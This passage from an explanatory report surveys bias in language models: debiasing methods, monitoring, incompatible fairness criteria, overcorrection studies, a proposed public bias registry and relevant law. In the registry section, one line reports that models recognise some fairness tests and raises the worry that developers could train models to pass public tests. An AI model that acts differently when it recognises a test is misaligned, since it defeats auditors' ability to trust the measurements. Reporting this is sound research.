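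| Lowest loss for the worst-off group | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Predictions improve a great deal for the smaller group but get worse for 95% of the examples. A model that learned to recognise the groups could avoid this trade-off, with a loss of 0.33 on the larger group and 0.50 on the smaller one. The smaller group's loss would still be higher because its text is harder to predict, so the procedure would keep concentrating on that group even though its loss could fall no further. Developers can correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the lowest achievable loss from each group's loss, but that estimate may be wrong.

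Using the method also requires knowing which group each example belongs to. Researchers developed it for classifiers trained on labelled examples, but pretraining text rarely shows who wrote it. Direct evidence on recent language models is scarce.

### Editing a finished model

Ordinary post-training changes stereotype scores little, but Xu and colleagues changed them a lot by editing a model's parameters. They trained small "editor" networks to calculate edits that would make a stereotyped sentence and its opposite equally probable, while leaving the probability of StereoSet's absurd sentences unchanged.

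For Llama 3 8B, the editors altered only the model's last two blocks of layers. The language modelling score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model assigns a higher probability to a meaningful sentence than to an absurd one.

| Type of bias | Stereotype score before | Stereotype score after | Change in language modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 72.3% | 49.2% | −13.4 points |
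| Race | 65.0% | 53.5% | −11.8 points |
| Religion | 60.9% | 51.1% | −10.0 points |

On the gender sentences, the edited model chose the absurd version about 18% of the time, up from 4%. Its accuracy on a yes-or-no reading test fell from 70% to 65%, but its score on a test of everyday reasoning stayed about the same.

The stereotype scores make the method look more general than it is, because the editor calculates each change from the same sentence pairs that the researchers then use to score the model. The results mainly show that the method can neutralise stereotypes someone has already listed. Xu and colleagues report that the edits also worked on sentences with the genders reversed or with similar meanings, but they did not test them on stories or hiring decisions.

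### Instructions in the prompt

Telling a model not to rely on stereotypes takes almost no effort and needs no access to its internals, but the results are uneven. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two such prompts on hiring tasks and found both ineffective.

More specific instructions seem to work better. Luo and colleagues prompted small reasoning models to review their own reasoning for repeated stereotypes and invented details. They report less bias on question-answering and open-ended tests, with equal or better accuracy. The method requires a second round of reasoning for every answer.

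A related method, Self-Debias, uses a prompt to find which words the model would favour if it were being biased, then makes those words less likely. When Xu and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 8B, the gender score fell only to 65.5%, and the language modelling score dropped by 40 points.

### Testing and monitoring in use

A bias test is most informative when it uses a model's output the same way the application will. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, studied six decision models, which give a probability for each of several options so that software can act on the most likely one. One question was who had written a child's phrase that contained no clue to gender. Cloudflare's clef-flash gave "girl" an average probability of 59% against "boy", but "girl" was the more likely of the two in 89% of its answers that named either. Software acting on the top answer would therefore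 show a strong leaning, even though the average probability suggests a mild one.

The makers of these models advise customers to act only on confident answers. Havinga checked this advice on BBQ questions about gender that lacked the information needed to answer them. IBM's granite-switch wrongly named a person 347 times, and 76% of those answers fitted a stereotype. A confidence threshold removed 135 of the wrong answers and cut the number of stereotyped ones from about 264 to 180, but raised their share of the remaining wrong answers to 85%. The share also rose in two other models and fell in one.

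Monitoring after release can find problems that nobody thought to test for, but it needs a lot of data. Suppose a model shortlists 40% of men and 37% of equally qualified women. An employer would need about 4,100 applicants of each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level. The employer must also record each applicant's gender, and it never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Matched-pair tests need fewer cases, but they use invented applicants.

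Human oversight costs staff time and catches less than one might hope, since people tend to follow a moderately biased model.

### Why fairness criteria conflict

Anyone who monitors a system must decide which rates should be equal, and some can't be equal at the same time. This became widely known through COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The program's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

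Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings go together. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Precision is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend, and the miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low risk. The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it rates high risk, must then be

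p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%, and both have a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 100 | 40 |
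| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The program is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but people in group A who don't reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high risk as those in group B. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping precision at 80% would raise the group's miss rate to 80%. The program also fails statistical parity, because it rates 50% of group A and 20% of group B as high risk.

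Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. They considered three conditions: a score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group, and the average score should be the same across groups both for people who reoffend and for people who don't. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

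The base rates themselves may be wrong, since arrest records partly reflect where police patrol.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model whenever its output becomes a yes-or-no decision with a right answer, such as whether a post contains a threat. It doesn't apply to a story about an engineer, because whichever gender the model gives the engineer, the choice can't be a false positive. In open-ended text, the conflict is between matching the world's proportions and treating every group alike.

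*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that no general-purpose model can meet such formal standards across all its uses. Developers can't hide group membership from a model that reads ordinary text, different uses call for different standards, and a system built from fair parts can still be unfair. This is a strong argument against certifying a model as fair in general, but an employer can still test one model for bias on one task.

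### When remedies overshoot

Attempts to reduce bias may also create the opposite bias. Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, asked three OpenAI models to imagine who had written 40 childish phrases, half with a feminine cue such as a doll and half with a masculine one such as a Superman figure. GPT-4 attributed masculine phrases to female writers more often than feminine phrases to male writers, averaging 0.31 and 0.04 respectively on a scale from 0 (always the stereotyped gender) to 1 (always the opposite). In a separate test, it rated the acceptability of abusing a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse at 4.2 out of 7, and that of abusing a woman at 1. Fulgu and Capraro suspected that post-training had focused on including and protecting women.

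Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, repeated the tests on ten newer models, released between April 2025 and June 2026. On the phrases, two models showed the earlier asymmetry, three showed the reverse and five showed neither. Results on the moral question were more consistent. Six models rated abusing a man as more acceptable than abusing a woman, by 5.1 points for GPT-5.5 but only 0.3 for Claude Fable 5, and none showed a significant difference in the other direction.

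A model that answers "girl" more often regardless of the phrase would produce the old asymmetry without any special effort to put girls in boys' roles. Havinga therefore added phrases with no gender cue. When forced to choose, two of the six decision models answered "girl" more than 80% of the time, though one of them always chose "can't tell" when that was an option. The moral asymmetry was more robust, appearing in all six models across ten wordings. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) also found that models described the same misconduct more punitively when a man had committed it.

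*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar pattern in hiring tests, with 22 gender biases and 21 racial or ethnic ones in six models, all favouring women or minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may overcorrect, and that comparing models before and after post-training would help to test this.

Wang, Shen and Thaler compared how pretrained and post-trained models select job candidates. Across 177 occupations, post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten pairs of pretrained and post-trained models, post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and the disadvantage for disabled candidates 2.5 times as large.

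These multiples overstate how much post-training changed the models' treatment of groups in particular. The pretrained models barely responded to education or experience either, and post-training multiplied the weight they gave qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5. Much of the increase may reflect the models learning to choose between candidates at all.

Whether a preference for Black candidates is a bias or a correction depends on the standard. It violates equal treatment, since the candidates are otherwise identical. But in the field experiments that Wang, Shen and Thaler used for comparison, human employers responded to Black candidates 32% less often, and some people would defend a preference that offsets this. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found a preference for non-White candidates in most of the models tested when job advertisements used inclusive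 language. The researchers use "overcorrection" as a descriptive label because the question is contested, but warn that such a preference may create legal risk.

The label can also hide the usual bias against women. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* found that most models rated women as more hirable than men but recommended paying them less.

### Differences that a fair model should recognise

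Some unequal treatment is lawful or factually correct. The American military draft applies only to men, and a synagogue may restrict some jobs to Jewish applicants. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that most fairness tests reward models for ignoring such differences. They reviewed 37 tests and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault.

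They then wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them alike. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, which scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests, rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Prompts telling three larger models to avoid bias made them worse at recognising relevant differences in nearly every test. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would deny it after being told to be fair. The models tested dated from late 2024.

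Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise relevant differences between groups but default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule. Their prompt has the model decide whether group membership should matter in the situation before answering. Across ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, this prompt gave the best results in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test.

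That measure covers only questions where a difference matters, so it doesn't penalise a model for drawing distinctions everywhere. Wang, Phan and colleagues had found that prompts encouraging models to notice differences also led them to draw unwarranted distinctions. Some of the answers marked as correct are value judgements. One question is whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, and people who oppose affirmative action would reject the marked answer.

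### A public registry of biases

Marin-Llobet and colleagues doubt that any simple method will remove bias entirely. They propose that independent auditors run the same tests on every model and publish the results in a public registry, so that people can see whether new models are improving. Many of the tests would be indirect, because a model can reject a stereotype when asked about it and still act on it.

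They propose four ways to give the results consequences, all borrowed from other industries. Regulators could limit how biased new models may be and tighten the limit over time, as they do with the energy use of refrigerators. They could bar biased models from high-stakes work, as they restrict drugs with side effects, or tax them, as they tax inefficient cars. Developers could share legal liability with the companies that use their models. One of the three authors, Steven Lehr, discloses that he owns part of a company that works on debiasing models.

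The authors accept that heavy regulation could hamper progress. Another objection is that developers could train their models to pass a public set of tests. Auditors could keep some questions secret, but that would make the results harder for outsiders to check. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models also recognise some fairness tests.

A tax or a minimum standard also requires regulators to decide which of two models is more biased. In Bolzoni and Capraro's study, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V4-Flash both had a gender gap of zero, because Llama rated every act of violence completely unacceptable and DeepSeek rated every one completely acceptable. Regulators would also have to decide whether an advantage for Black applicants counts as bias, and which of several incompatible fairness criteria to enforce.

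These objections apply more to penalties than to publishing results. Havinga found no bias measurements in the documentation he checked for the decision models, although customers can use these models to make decisions about people. A registry would at least give those customers published results to consult.

### What the law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, to examine their training and test data for possible biases and take steps to correct them. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months for such systems.

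In the United States, federal law forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex or disability, whatever tools they use, but no federal statute specifically requires bias tests of language models. New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no pass mark. The audit does not have to cover disability, so it could miss the penalty that Wang, Shen and Thaler found.
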